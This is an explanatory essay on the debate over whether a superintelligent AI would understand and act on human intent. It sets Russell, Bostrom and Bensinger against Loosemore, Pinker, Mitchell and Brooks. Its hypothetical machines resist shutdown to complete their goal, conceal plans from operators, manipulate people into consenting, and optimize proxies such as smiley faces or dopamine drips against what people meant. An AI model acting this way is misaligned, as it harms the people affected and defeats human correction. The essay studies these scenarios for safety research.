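# Would a truly intelligent AI understand what we meant? Critics of Stuart Russell's argument and the replies

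## Russell's claim and the objection that intelligence includes understanding intent

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author, with Peter Norvig, of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Since at least 2014 he has argued that a highly capable AI system with no malice could do enormous harm, up to human extinction, because people gave it a wrong or incomplete goal. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) makes the case at length. Researchers call the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want "AI alignment."

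Several critics, including the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, think the scenario makes no sense. Their arguments differ, but all start from a common first reaction to Russell's examples, that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would surely be clever enough to see that nobody wanted that outcome. The usual reply is that a machine can know what somebody wants without being motivated to act on it.

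Here, *intent* means what a person wants from an instruction, including unstated conditions. A system's *objective* means the criterion its choices actually serve, which may differ from what its designers had in mind.

### How a stated objective goes wrong

Russell begins with a definition of intelligence that *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end for granted. AI researchers applied this idea to machines, calling a machine intelligent to the extent that one can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Russell calls the resulting way of building AI the *standard model*. People supply a fixed objective, and the machine works out how to optimize it. A planning program takes a cost function and a goal, and looks for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal and minimizes the cost function. A reinforcement learning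 system, which learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, looks for the behavior with the highest expected total reward, usually counting later rewards for less. Economists, statisticians and control engineers similarly optimize quantities used in their own fields.

Nothing in this setup checks whether the objective is a good one, and problems arise when people leave out something they care about. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) supposes that the world has *n* variables and the objective depends on only *k* of them. An optimizer will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, since moving them doesn't lower its score. If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

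Mitchell replied to an example in a *New York Times* essay by Russell (2019). In the example, as quoted in Mitchell's *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, a superintelligent climate control system has the job of restoring carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and "believes the solution is to reduce the human population to zero".

Suppose a machine's objective is to minimize |*C* − 280|, where *C* is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million and 280 is the preindustrial level. Suppose also that a slow, peaceful plan would bring *C* down to 285, while a plan that eliminates the human population would bring it to 280. The objective doesn't include the number of living people, so the machine picks the lethal plan, and it would do so even if that plan came only a hundredth of a part per million closer to 280. An engineer who noticed this could add a term for human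 survival, but the objective would still omit everything else, such as food, freedom and the oceans. Russell remarks that in stories about genies, the third wish is always to undo the first two.

Within the standard model, greater competence makes an omission from the objective more dangerous. A stronger optimizer considers more plans and sees further ahead, so it can do at least as well on the stated objective as a weaker one, but nothing stops it from changing the variables that the objective leaves out. It could find a plan that eliminates people, which a thermostat could not. A capable machine would also foresee attempts to correct it. Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. The robot needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off, because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. People who notice the missing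 condition too late may therefore be unable to add it.

Russell thinks the problem stayed hidden until recently because AI systems were weak and confined to laboratories. As an example of harm already done, he says that social media algorithms that optimize clicks have manipulated users' preferences, with disastrous results for democracy. The evidence is weaker than his wording suggests. *Book Review*, an essay on *Human Compatible* from the blog Slate Star Codex, cites studies which found that YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalize viewers, though it adds that this may hold only for the newer version of the algorithm. Russell's general argument doesn't depend on this example. It requires that something people value stands in the way of a higher score, and that the machine really is optimizing a fixed criterion that leaves that thing out.

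The argument doesn't require the machine to misunderstand anyone. The climate system's belief is about what would lower carbon dioxide, and it may well be correct. But the example also uses the word "job", and people usually assign jobs in words, which the worker then has to interpret. Readers will see the outcome as a grotesque misreading if they picture an order in English, but not if they picture a formula in a program. Mitchell's essay follows the first reading and opens with machines that misinterpret human desires.

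### The objection and the claims inside it

With its premises numbered, the objection runs as follows.

1. A machine able to remake the world against human resistance would have to understand the world extremely well, people included.
2. A machine that understood people that well would know what they meant by an instruction, including the conditions they never mentioned.
3. A machine that knew what people meant would act on it.
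4. A machine that wipes out humanity to lower carbon dioxide is not acting on what people meant.
5. So no machine could be both capable enough to carry out such a plan and disposed to do it.

The first two premises imply that a sufficiently intelligent AI would know what people meant. This can be called the *comprehension claim*. Russell and his defenders have little reason to dispute it. An AI planning to get rid of eight billion people would need to predict accurately how they would respond, and if it could do that, it could also predict that they would object.

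Premise 3 is the difficult part of the argument because it can mean two things. On one reading, the *motivation claim*, an AI that knew what people meant would act on it for that reason. This is a claim about every possible mind, so one coherent counterexample refutes it. Human life seems to supply many, such as a tax adviser who knows exactly what the legislature meant and still files a return that exploits the law's wording.

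On the other reading, premise 3 is the *development claim* that the ordinary ways of building a highly intelligent AI would also give it the disposition to act on what people meant. Tax advisers are not a counterexample to this claim. It is a claim about engineering, so it could hold for most systems and fail for a few, and evidence about real systems bears on it directly. It also supports a weaker conclusion. The motivation claim implies that Russell's climate machine is incoherent, while the development claim implies only that nobody is likely to build it.

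The critics often conflate these claims, and so do some of the replies. The critics also have different targets. Pinker and Mitchell debate Russell directly, while Loosemore wrote before *Human Compatible* came out and criticized other authors who shared its premise that a machine could be superintelligent and still pursue a goal its makers never meant.

### Brooks's version and Russell's answer

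The shortest version of the dispute is an exchange between Brooks and Russell. In an essay on mistaken predictions about AI, Brooks (2017) quoted an author, whom he declined to name, describing a machine whose only goal is to maximize the number of paper clips. The machine sets about converting all the available mass in the reachable universe into them. Brooks replied that no such program could exist "in any version of the real world". He argued that it would have to be smart enough to find ways to subvert human society in pursuit of goals that humans had set, "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems" for those same humans. He called the idea that technology might evolve this way "just plain dumb".

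In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an IEEE Spectrum article drawn from his book, Russell answers that such behavior is possible and, on Brooks's own description, inevitable. He argues that if the best plan for reaching the goal causes problems for people, as Brooks supposes, those problems must involve things that people value and the goal leaves out. The machine may know all about these problems, but Russell writes that "by definition" it will not recognize them as problematic.

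This reply works against the half of Brooks's sentence about comprehension. Brooks treats the machine's ignorance as necessary to the scenario, and Russell shows that the scenario can happen without it. But the reply relies heavily on the words "by definition", which describe a machine that already has a fixed objective with something missing. Brooks had said that the world would never get to such a machine, and a definition cannot settle whether he was right.

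Russell addresses this point in the same article, noting that reinforcement learning algorithms are completely general and accept any reward signal, so nothing in the method screens out bad objectives. That is true of the algorithms, but it is weaker evidence about engineers, who test what they build and discard much of it. Brooks asserts more than he argues. He even describes a small, real case of the kind Russell has in mind, in which someone buys an airline ticket and then sees advertisements for tickets to the same city on page after page. Brooks blames "poorly designed evaluation functions", which is close to Russell's diagnosis, but sets the case aside because the system is dumb. He and Russell disagree about whether a more intelligent system would have corrected the evaluation function or only optimized it more effectively.

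### Hume, Bostrom and the gap between knowing and wanting

Russell traces his answer to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, whom he credits with refuting the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system would develop the right goals by itself. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, summarizes the relevant doctrine, which is that beliefs, even beliefs about what it would be good to do, cannot move anyone to act without some desire. The climate machine might believe that "the operators would hate this," but that belief would stop it only if the operators' wishes mattered to its objective. Otherwise, the machine might still use the belief, for instance to work out what to conceal from them.

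"Refuted" is too strong, since philosophers still argue over Hume's theory. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose writing on superintelligence Russell builds on, deliberately avoided relying entirely on it. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Bostrom allows some exceptions: a very simple system may lack the memory for a complex goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which does not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver.

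Bostrom gives three ways the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves. A strong enough standing desire might override the motivating belief. High intelligence might not bring that belief with it. Or a system might be built so differently from us that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires. Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in any richer sense, using the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner. So if a critic defines "truly intelligent" to exclude a machine indifferent to human wishes, the definition doesn't change the machine's ability to plan and act.

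All this counts strongly against the motivation claim but has little bearing on the development claim. As Bostrom explains in a footnote, the thesis concerns which combinations are logically possible, and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent any particular goal. It therefore cannot be used to predict which of the possible minds a given method of building AI will produce.

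In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom answers the common-sense objection with the example of an AI whose final goal is to make people happy. It achieves this by reducing them to an endlessly repeating recording of a drugged, digitized mental episode. The objection is that a superintelligent machine must realize nobody meant this. Bostrom replies that "the AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", but its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant when they wrote the code. The Conversation's popular article *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* puts this perhaps most neatly: "Its motivation is its programming, not what the programming should have been." *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives the same answer for a machine that is told to make people smile and does so by manipulating their facial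 muscles.

Bostrom's remark describes a finished machine whose goal is already set. If a system understood human happiness fairly well earlier, while training was still shaping its goals, its developers might be able to use that understanding. The remark doesn't rule out this possibility, which a defender of the development claim needs.

### Russell's remedy

Russell also wants machines that work out what people mean. He proposes that a machine's only purpose should be to realize human values, and that it should start out uncertain what those values are and learn about them from people's choices. An order then counts as evidence about what someone wants. *Book Review* explains this with a robot that hears "Make paperclips!", asks before doing anything drastic, and takes its owner's lunge for the off-switch as a sign that it has got something wrong. The mathematical version is an *assistance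 game*, in which a human and a robot both aim to satisfy the human's preferences, but only the human knows what they are. Under suitable assumptions, the robot has no incentive to prevent the human from switching it off.

Russell thinks these habits have to be designed in, so that machines respond to human values "by their very constitution". He does not expect them to come with intelligence. He does expect some help from the market, because a robot that cooked the family cat, unaware that the cat's sentimental value outweighed its nutritional value, would put the domestic robot industry out of business. He therefore partly agrees with the development claim, but he holds that the standard model itself must be abandoned, however strong the commercial pressure for machines that understand their owners.

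## Loosemore's argument that the feared scenarios contradict themselves

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State, went further than Brooks, who thought that nobody would ever arrive at the paper-clip machine. Loosemore argued that the usual descriptions of such machines contradict themselves, first in a 2012 essay on what he called the fallacy of dumb superintelligence. He complained that the AI in these stories can outwit the whole human race, yet thinks it can make people happy by doing something that everyone on the planet is begging it not to do. He saw no reason to expect an AI that reasons so badly about happiness to reason brilliantly about how to stop people from unplugging it.

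Loosemore made the full argument two years later in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He argued that the scenarios are logically incoherent, and that a machine built as they describe would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

### The nanny and the smiley faces

The nanny example comes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote in the *New Yorker* in 2012 that a computer programmed to maximize human pleasure might put us all on an intravenous dopamine drip. Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gave a similar example in which the machine rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore remarks that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, whereas Muehlhauser calls the machine superintelligent.

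Loosemore has a point about the wording. Muehlhauser introduced his machine as one "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence towards humanity", and a benevolent agent doesn't force people into jars. But the rest of the example describes a program that maximizes happiness, which is not the same as benevolence. Removing the word "benevolence" would resolve the contradiction, but the machine would be just as dangerous.

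The smiley faces come from a dispute between Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. In 2001 Hibbard proposed that superintelligent machines should value human happiness. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if engineers trained a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, then hard-wired a powerful AI to pursue whatever the network classified as a smile. The network might also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. The AI would appear to work well during development, but once it could build things molecule by molecule, it might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard replied in 2006 that Yudkowsky was assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet so unintelligent that it "cannot distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face". Loosemore finds this reply quite reasonable.

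Loosemore overlooks that Yudkowsky's machine has two separate ways of recognizing things, a trained network and its general knowledge of the world. Suppose the network gives a smiling person a score of 0.97 and a molecular smiley face 0.99. The machine's general knowledge may include the fact that the smiley face is a speck of matter with no feelings. The machine will still make the smiley faces, because it ranks its plans by the network's score and not by that knowledge. Yudkowsky added in 2011 that excluding every fake face wouldn't help much, since the machine would then turn all available matter into as many smiling human faces as it could.

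Hibbard later dropped his opposition. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, he lists among his writings a 2012 piece called "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column". That year he also won a prize from MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, for a paper on how to avoid unintended AI behavior. In 2019 he praised Russell's *Human Compatible*, partly because he thought it vindicated that paper.

### Code that asks first

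Yudkowsky suspected that people who find the smiley faces absurd are imagining a ghost in the machine, a sensible agent that reads its own code and declines to run the stupid parts. Loosemore answers that no ghost is necessary, because programmers could add "checking code" that compares the machine's plans with what they say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this "an extremely good idea", but he worried that a machine told to maximize the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to check with people before acting would rewire their brains without asking first. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper posted in 2015 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, he accuses Yudkowsky of slipping in a rule that efficiency trumps everything else, and says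 designers could simply give efficiency a lower priority.

Yudkowsky and Loosemore are describing different programs. Yudkowsky's maximizes the programmers' satisfaction, which brain surgery increases. Loosemore's must get permission before it starts any plan, however large the expected benefit, so Yudkowsky's example doesn't work against it. But somebody still has to define that condition in terms the machine can apply, including what counts as consent. If the definition only requires the machine to ask and get a yes, the machine could meet it by manipulating people into agreeing.

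When a LessWrong commenter pressed Loosemore on this, he replied that the AI would first check whether a plan gives people choices or forces something on them. If the plan looked forceful, the AI would survey a sample of people, and at any hint of objections it would ask everyone, even 100 billion people. It would not force the plan on anyone who objected, and people could refuse a plan because even human experts couldn't understand it. The commenter thought the hard part was finding the concept of force inside the AI. The machine might have a concept that matched ours on every example anyone tried but differed in some important case, such as psychological manipulation using only text. Loosemore answered that the right kind of machine would automatically classify manipulation as force, because its concepts of manipulation, deception, harm and unfriendliness would all be connected. His confidence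 in checking code therefore depends on his views about how to build a mind.

### Two ways to build a mind

Loosemore thinks his opponents believe in these disasters because they assume all intelligent machines will be of one kind, which he calls "Canonical Logical AI". Its core is a set of symbols, each standing for something definite in the world. Logical rules join the symbols into statements, each with a degree of truth, and derive new statements from old ones. A separate system holds the goals, also written as statements, and breaks them into subgoals. It chooses the plan with the highest expected utility, the average value of the plan's possible outcomes weighted by probability. In such a machine, one badly written goal can lead to disaster.

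Loosemore prefers a design he calls "swarm relaxation", whose elements need not stand for anything identifiable. Each element keeps adjusting its state to satisfy many weak constraints linking it to the others, and no single constraint can determine the result. His example in the LessWrong discussion is an early model of how people recognize words, in which units for letters and units for words strengthen or weaken each other until the network settles. If the first three letters of a word are WOR and a smudge leaves it unclear whether the last is K or R, the unit for WORK strengthens K. Loosemore would build motivation in the same way, so that a plan to drug everyone would conflict with many constraints at once.

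He also argues that nobody has built a logical AI with anything like human general intelligence, whereas about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences exist, namely people. This may show which design can produce general intelligence, but it is little evidence of which is safe. Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that some of those people will kill someone for interfering with their plans.

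### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

Loosemore's central argument is that a logical AI could not be both superintelligent and dangerous in the way the scenarios require. He imagines the programmers telling the nanny that its reasoning engine can make mistakes, that a design error which sets it against their intentions is a perfect example, and that the drip plan is therefore a mistake. He says the scenario works only if the machine replies "I don't care." He calls the assumption behind this reply the *Doctrine of Logical Infallibility*, which holds that once the machine has reached a conclusion, no evidence can make it doubt its reasoning.

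Yet a superintelligent machine would know that it is fallible. It would know that many of its abstract symbols have no clear reference, that new information can overturn its beliefs, and that its probabilities contain errors. It would also know that engineers may still be revising its reasoning methods, and that it often has to cut a search short, so its conclusion may depend on where it stopped. The feared scenarios require it to know all this and still act as if it could not be wrong, which Loosemore thinks no coherent system could tolerate.

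Loosemore cites Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) as evidence that people assume the doctrine. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an enormously powerful "Golem Genie" that recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values, a trait they call literalness. Loosemore takes literalness to be the same thing as the doctrine, but that is a strained reading. Muehlhauser and Helm are writing about how hard it is to specify what people want. Their genie acts on a bad specification, and it could do so however modest it was about matters of fact.

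The 2015 version adds a better argument. If the machine ignores an obvious error over the dopamine drip, Loosemore asks, why suppose it never did so before? He thinks it more likely that it "spent its entire childhood pulling the same kind of stunt", in which case it could never have become superintelligent. This argument works well for mistakes about the world, because a machine that dismissed evidence about chemistry or human behavior would fail at most tasks, and its developers would fix or scrap it. But an unwanted objective doesn't have to hurt performance in that way. While the machine is weak, pleasing people may be its only way to get smiles, so the developers would see nothing wrong.

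Loosemore ends optimistically, predicting that a logical AI would recognize the flaw in its design and turn itself into a swarm relaxation system, in which the checking code makes the final decision on every plan. It would do this to make itself more stable, not out of regard for human values. In the 2015 version, the engineers recruit the AI to help redesign itself long before it has access to any dopamine. But a machine that redesigns itself needs a standard for judging the new design, and in the logical design that standard is its existing goal. It would have good reason to improve its reasoning, but none to install a check that blocks the outcome it is working toward.

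### Bensinger's reply

Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong writer, had answered the 2012 essay in 2013, before the paper appeared. His reply was that the genie knows but doesn't care. He fully accepted the comprehension claim but held, as Bostrom did, that a machine can understand a wish without wanting to grant it. He added that the builders can't get help from the finished superintelligence when they write its first version.

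This first version, or "seed", is central to his argument. People write the seed's goal when neither they nor the seed fully understands human values. The seed then improves itself, which at first only requires it to be good at programming, not moral psychology. By the time it understands people well, it already has a goal, and it judges any proposed change to that goal by the goal itself. Suppose the builders had told the seed to drop its original values and become friendly once it was smart enough to know what "friendly" means. They would still have had to write that instruction in a form the seed could follow, using whatever signs of friendliness they could think of at the time. If they got one of those signs wrong, the later superintelligence would aim at the wrong thing. If the builders did find code that made the machine care about their true intentions, that code, rather than the machine's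 intelligence, would already have solved the problem.

Loosemore replied that he had never made the argument Bensinger refuted, that an AI too dumb to understand "be friendly" is too dumb to be dangerous. His argument was about consistency. He described an AI that says its goal is a certain class of results, X, and gives a description of X that everyone accepts. Its goal code then recommends an action that violates every part of the description, and the AI carries it out while sincerely believing that it is still pursuing X. Loosemore argued that an AI so incoherent about its main purpose would be incoherent elsewhere too. He added that a sensible programmer would write the goal code to include a check against the description, so that the AI would want to check as much as it wanted anything else.

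A LessWrong commenter responded that the AI's goal had been Z all along, that Z had only looked like X during testing, and that the AI was pursuing Z coherently. Loosemore replied that he was bound by the terms of other people's scenario. Muehlhauser had told a radio audience that a superintelligence might sincerely think it was making us happy when it put us on a drip.

If the AI is sincerely trying to do what its programmers meant by "happy", the drip plan is a blunder that a superintelligence should catch, but it is no blunder if the AI is maximizing a measurement that they labeled "happiness". Loosemore therefore refutes a loosely worded scenario that some of his opponents did put forward, but not the version with Z, which Russell's argument needs and Bensinger was defending. Loosemore proposes to prevent Z by building the check into the goal, and that engineering would have to work in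 practice.

### Doubting a belief and doubting a goal

Several people in the 2015 discussion told Loosemore that he had run together doubt about facts and doubt about goals. A little notation makes the difference clear. A logical AI of the kind he describes chooses the plan *a* that maximizes

Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*),

where *s* ranges over the possible outcomes, P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *s* if the machine carries out plan *a*, and U(*s*) is the value that its objective gives to that outcome. Nearly everything on Loosemore's list of reasons for humility is a reason to distrust P. A modest nanny would run more trials and ask for advice about whether the drip really does produce pleasure. But it could do all that without ever questioning U.

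The item about abstract symbols is different from the others on the list. If the objective is a sentence containing the word "happiness", and the machine knows that its abstract symbols have no clear reference, then it should be unsure what it has been asked to maximize. The programmers' protests would be evidence about what the word means. Suppose the machine gives a 90% probability to "happiness" meaning pleasant brain chemistry and 10% to its meaning a life that people endorse. The drip is worth 100 on the first meaning and −1,000 on the second, while leaving people alone is worth 10 on either. The drip then has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so the machine leaves people alone. If it were certain of the first meaning, it would use the drip, because 100 is more than 10.

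Admitting that it is fallible therefore commits a machine to revising its objective only if its designers built it to treat the objective as something it might have wrong. Russell's own proposal is very close to this. Even such a machine has some fixed rule about what counts as evidence. One commenter described an AI programmed to do whatever its programmers say will make humans happy. Its programmers could convince it that it had misheard them, but nobody could convince it to listen to the rest of humanity instead. Another commenter argued that any reason for changing a goal must appeal to some higher goal, so the chain of reasons must end in a goal the machine does not revise.

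Loosemore replied that when he presented the paper, Steve Omohundro, whom he had also criticized, readily agreed that the doctrine was implicit in the kinds of AI they were discussing. He also said that the doctrine was only shorthand for the behavior his opponents described, in which a machine sticks to the literal reading of its goal despite overwhelming evidence that the reading is wrong. And he denied that a machine needs a supreme goal at all, since a mass of contextual constraints could keep its motivation on course.

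Another participant noticed that his shorthand covers two different machines. One does something stupid because it thinks its conclusion is correct. The other sees that the plan is stupid by its makers' standards and carries it out anyway. Only the first has to believe in its own infallibility. Loosemore saw no substantial difference and said his opponents had never thought the behavior through. But in the same exchange he conceded that with certain planning mechanisms you "absolutely would get" the crazy behaviors in the scenarios. He wasn't worried, because he thought AIs with such mechanisms would behave too erratically to ever become superintelligent. That argument is a form of the development claim, a prediction about which designs can become powerful, and no longer a charge of logical contradiction.

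The same issue determines whether he committed the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone protects a generalization by redefining its terms ("no *true* superintelligence would do that"). Loosemore compares himself to someone who hears that a sea slug bit off a swimmer's leg and replies that no sea slug could have done it. That reply is legitimate because we have independent knowledge of a sea slug's mouth. The defense is fair, but it requires comparable knowledge of the machine. Loosemore's evidence is that an AI able to ignore such a contradiction must be hopeless at handling context. But the nanny could be excellent at using context whenever doing so helped it maximize pleasure.

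### Where today's neural networks fit

Loosemore wrote that nobody had yet built a general AI on swarm relaxation principles, and he blamed the field's slow progress on its devotion to logical designs. He was largely right about logic. The general-purpose systems that have since appeared are neural networks. A large language model stores what it has learned in billions of numerical weights, not in a core of symbols with fixed meanings, and many small influences combine to produce each word. Loosemore thought that the phrase "the unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning", from a lecture by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, described the behavior he expected from swarm systems.

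Language models are more like Loosemore's swarm than his logical design on the inside, but they only partly resemble it. Most pass information through a fixed series of layers, and their elements don't keep adjusting to one another until they settle. Their training also resembles the logical design, because developers adjust all of the weights to improve a single number, such as the accuracy of the model's predictions or, in reinforcement learning, the reward. Loosemore called reinforcement learning "just a disaster" and thought it absurd as the main principle of a mind, yet developers now use it heavily.

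This matters because his claim that swarm systems would be safe assumes that the weak constraints fail independently. Suppose a majority of eleven constraints decides a judgment, and each constraint is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. If they all go wrong together, it is wrong 1 time in 10. A LessWrong commenter doubted that the errors would be independent, and Loosemore admitted that systems like these come with no mathematical guarantee of correct behavior. Training on a single score gives more reason for doubt, because a flaw in the score can push many weights in the same wrong direction.

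Neural networks also pose problems for Bensinger's argument. He wrote as though programmers would put a goal into the seed by hand, but nobody writes a language model's objective that way. His main point still holds, because a machine has no more reason to abandon a learned objective than a handwritten one, and Yudkowsky's smile detector was already a learned objective. His assumption that the goal comes first and the understanding of people later is weaker. Language models learn a great deal about what people mean from ordinary text before developers train them to behave as assistants, so the developers can draw on that understanding while they are still shaping the objective. In one method, a model criticizes its own answers against written principles and the developers train it on the improved versions, which loosely resembles Loosemore's checking code. Whatever signal the developers use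 can still be wrong, as Bensinger warned.

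## Pinker and Mitchell on common sense, and Russell's replies

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, bases his argument on what intelligence is and how engineers behave, not on a theory like Loosemore's about how to build a mind. The argument appears in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and in an essay he adapted from the book for the *Globe and Mail*. He writes that the fear of an AI destroying us as a side effect of some goal depends on two premises. One is that people are gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to "give it control of the universe without testing how it works". The other is that the AI could work out how to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet be "so imbecilic that it would wreak havoc based on elementary blunders of misunderstanding".

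Pinker repeats both premises in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay for the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, and calls the scenarios "self-refuting". One of his examples is an AI that floods a town because its only goal is to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level. He argues that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", so engineers couldn't forget to install it, and he says the same of the ability to interpret what a speaker intends in context.

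Earlier in the essay, Pinker dismisses a different fear, that intelligent machines would try to rule us. He says this confuses intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, and the goal itself is "extraneous to the intelligence". People seek dominance because natural selection gave them that drive, and a designed machine needn't have it. But by the same reasoning, intelligence alone wouldn't give a machine the goal of sparing the town.

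The two passages can be reconciled. Weighing conflicting goals is a skill a machine applies to the goals it already has, and reading intentions is a kind of knowledge. Neither gives it a new goal. On this reading, the dam controller could balance the water level against the cost of running the pumps, know that its operators want the town to stay dry, and flood it anyway because the town isn't part of its objective. The disaster then no longer requires a misunderstanding. Pinker's premise about testing is unaffected, because it concerns the engineers.

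### The 2020 debate with Russell

Pinker and Russell discussed this on a podcast in June 2020. In the Future of Life Institute's transcript, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020), Pinker effectively gives up the motivation claim. He accepts that what you want and how to get it are "two logically independent questions", and he calls the orthogonality thesis a fancy name for Hume's distinction between goals and intelligence.

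Pinker suggests a way to get from reason to morality. Anyone who needs to persuade others can't insist that only his own interests count, because there is no logical difference between "me" and "you". This leads to something like the Golden Rule. The argument has force among creatures who depend on how others treat them, but a machine that could remake the world despite human resistance would have much less need to persuade anyone.

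Pinker mainly objected that even stupid artifacts serve several goals. Car designers install brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter because getting from A to B as fast as possible isn't their only goal. He concluded that an optimizer that pursued one goal regardless of everything else would be "self-evidently unintelligent, not superintelligent". He also quoted Russell's own remark that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down, because people just call it building bridges.

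Russell replied that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean that a machine always behaves as we would wish. If you define the word that way, he said, "then there isn't an issue", but you still have to explain how to create such a machine. He proposed dropping the word and using "superoptimizer" instead. Pinker agreed that a superoptimizer with a single goal would be a menace, but said that nobody would be foolish enough to empower one. This left them disagreeing only about whether anyone would build such a machine.

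Russell also said that whether a machine has one goal or many is a red herring. However many goals it has, together they amount to a ranking of possible futures, and the machine aims for the future that ranks highest. An objective with a thousand terms may still omit a million others. He said nobody's list of human values mentions the color of the sky, but many people would be upset if someone turned it orange with pink stripes.

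A small example makes this concrete. Suppose a machine has to divide 100 units of land among farms, homes and forest. People value the result at

√farms + √homes + √forest,

so each use matters, but extra land adds less and less. The designers forget the forest, and the machine maximizes only √farms + √homes. It picks 50 units of farms, 50 of homes and no forest, which is worth 7.07 + 7.07 + 0, or about 14.1, to people. An equal split of 33.3 units each would be worth 17.3 to them. By the machine's own objective, though, the equal split scores only 11.5, against 14.1 for its choice.

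The machine may have both abilities that Pinker identifies with intelligence. It balances the conflicting goals of farms and homes perfectly. It may also understand people well enough to work out the 17.3, and to know that one unit of forest would add 1 to their total while taking only 0.07 from the farms. It still prefers the plan with no forest, because its objective gives forest no weight.

Pinker had a good answer to examples like this. He said the scare stories all involve a ridiculously simple system with one goal, which engineers wouldn't put in charge of anything. Someone reviewing the land plan would notice the missing forest before anyone felled a tree. Of course, he said, we should "test the living daylights out of any system" before giving it control over anything.

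Russell doubted that testing could do so much. Intel tried billions of examples on its Pentium chip and still missed a flaw in the arithmetic circuitry. Testing a powerful AI would be much harder, because the results depend on how the algorithm and the world develop together. The testers would have to simulate the whole world and every way the system might use it.

Pinker argued that the complexity that prevents us from predicting the machine also prevents the machine from predicting us, so it will never have the near-miraculous powers in these stories. It would have to learn about the world by running experiments in real time. This is a sound objection to the idea of an all-knowing AI, and Russell agreed that some people who worry about AI imagine impossible feats of prediction. But a machine doesn't need to foresee everything to be dangerous. Programs have beaten the best human players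 of the board game Go with moves that nobody could have listed in advance. Testers would have to rule out every harmful plan, because the machine needs only one that works.

Pinker also rejected the idea that a goal-seeking machine would protect itself. He pointed out that his iPhone doesn't resist when he drops it in a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings to defend its colony. The phone is weak evidence because it doesn't make plans. The bee fits Russell's account, in which a machine preserves itself only when this serves its objective and would sacrifice itself if that served the objective better.

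Russell's best evidence about engineers came from an online exchange with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. LeCun had said that you would have to be extremely stupid to give a powerful system an incorrect objective and deploy it worldwide. Russell asked about optimizing for clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago, and when Russell asked why, he said it was the incorrect objective. The exchange shows that competent companies do deploy bad objectives worldwide, but also that Facebook noticed its mistake and changed the objective, as Pinker would expect. Russell worries more about a system capable enough to prevent such a change.

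Pinker and Russell disagreed less about the odds of catastrophe than their tone suggested. Russell said he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us, because there would probably be early warnings and people would respond with strong restrictions. He insisted only that someone has to point out the failure modes for that to happen. Pinker conceded that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of the AI community.

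### Mitchell's case that goals and common sense grow together

Pinker separates intelligence from goals, but Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that they can be separated. In the 2019 op-ed that answered Russell's climate example, she argues that Russell and Bostrom imagine a "pure" intelligence, with the breadth of a human mind and the speed and programmability of a computer, but no emotions or biases. She thinks the parts of human intelligence are too tightly integrated to be separated this way. If a machine ever became generally intelligent, she thinks its objectives would not simply be inserted but would develop with the rest of its intelligence, because it would be embedded in human society and culture. Common sense, values and social judgment would then temper how it pursued those objectives.

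Mitchell borrows an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". Your neurons do complex calculations, but you can't load your grocery bill into them to add it up. A thinking machine might be equally unable to use the arithmetic circuits it runs on. Mitchell concludes that we shouldn't assume a machine with a mind like ours would keep all the advantages of a computer.

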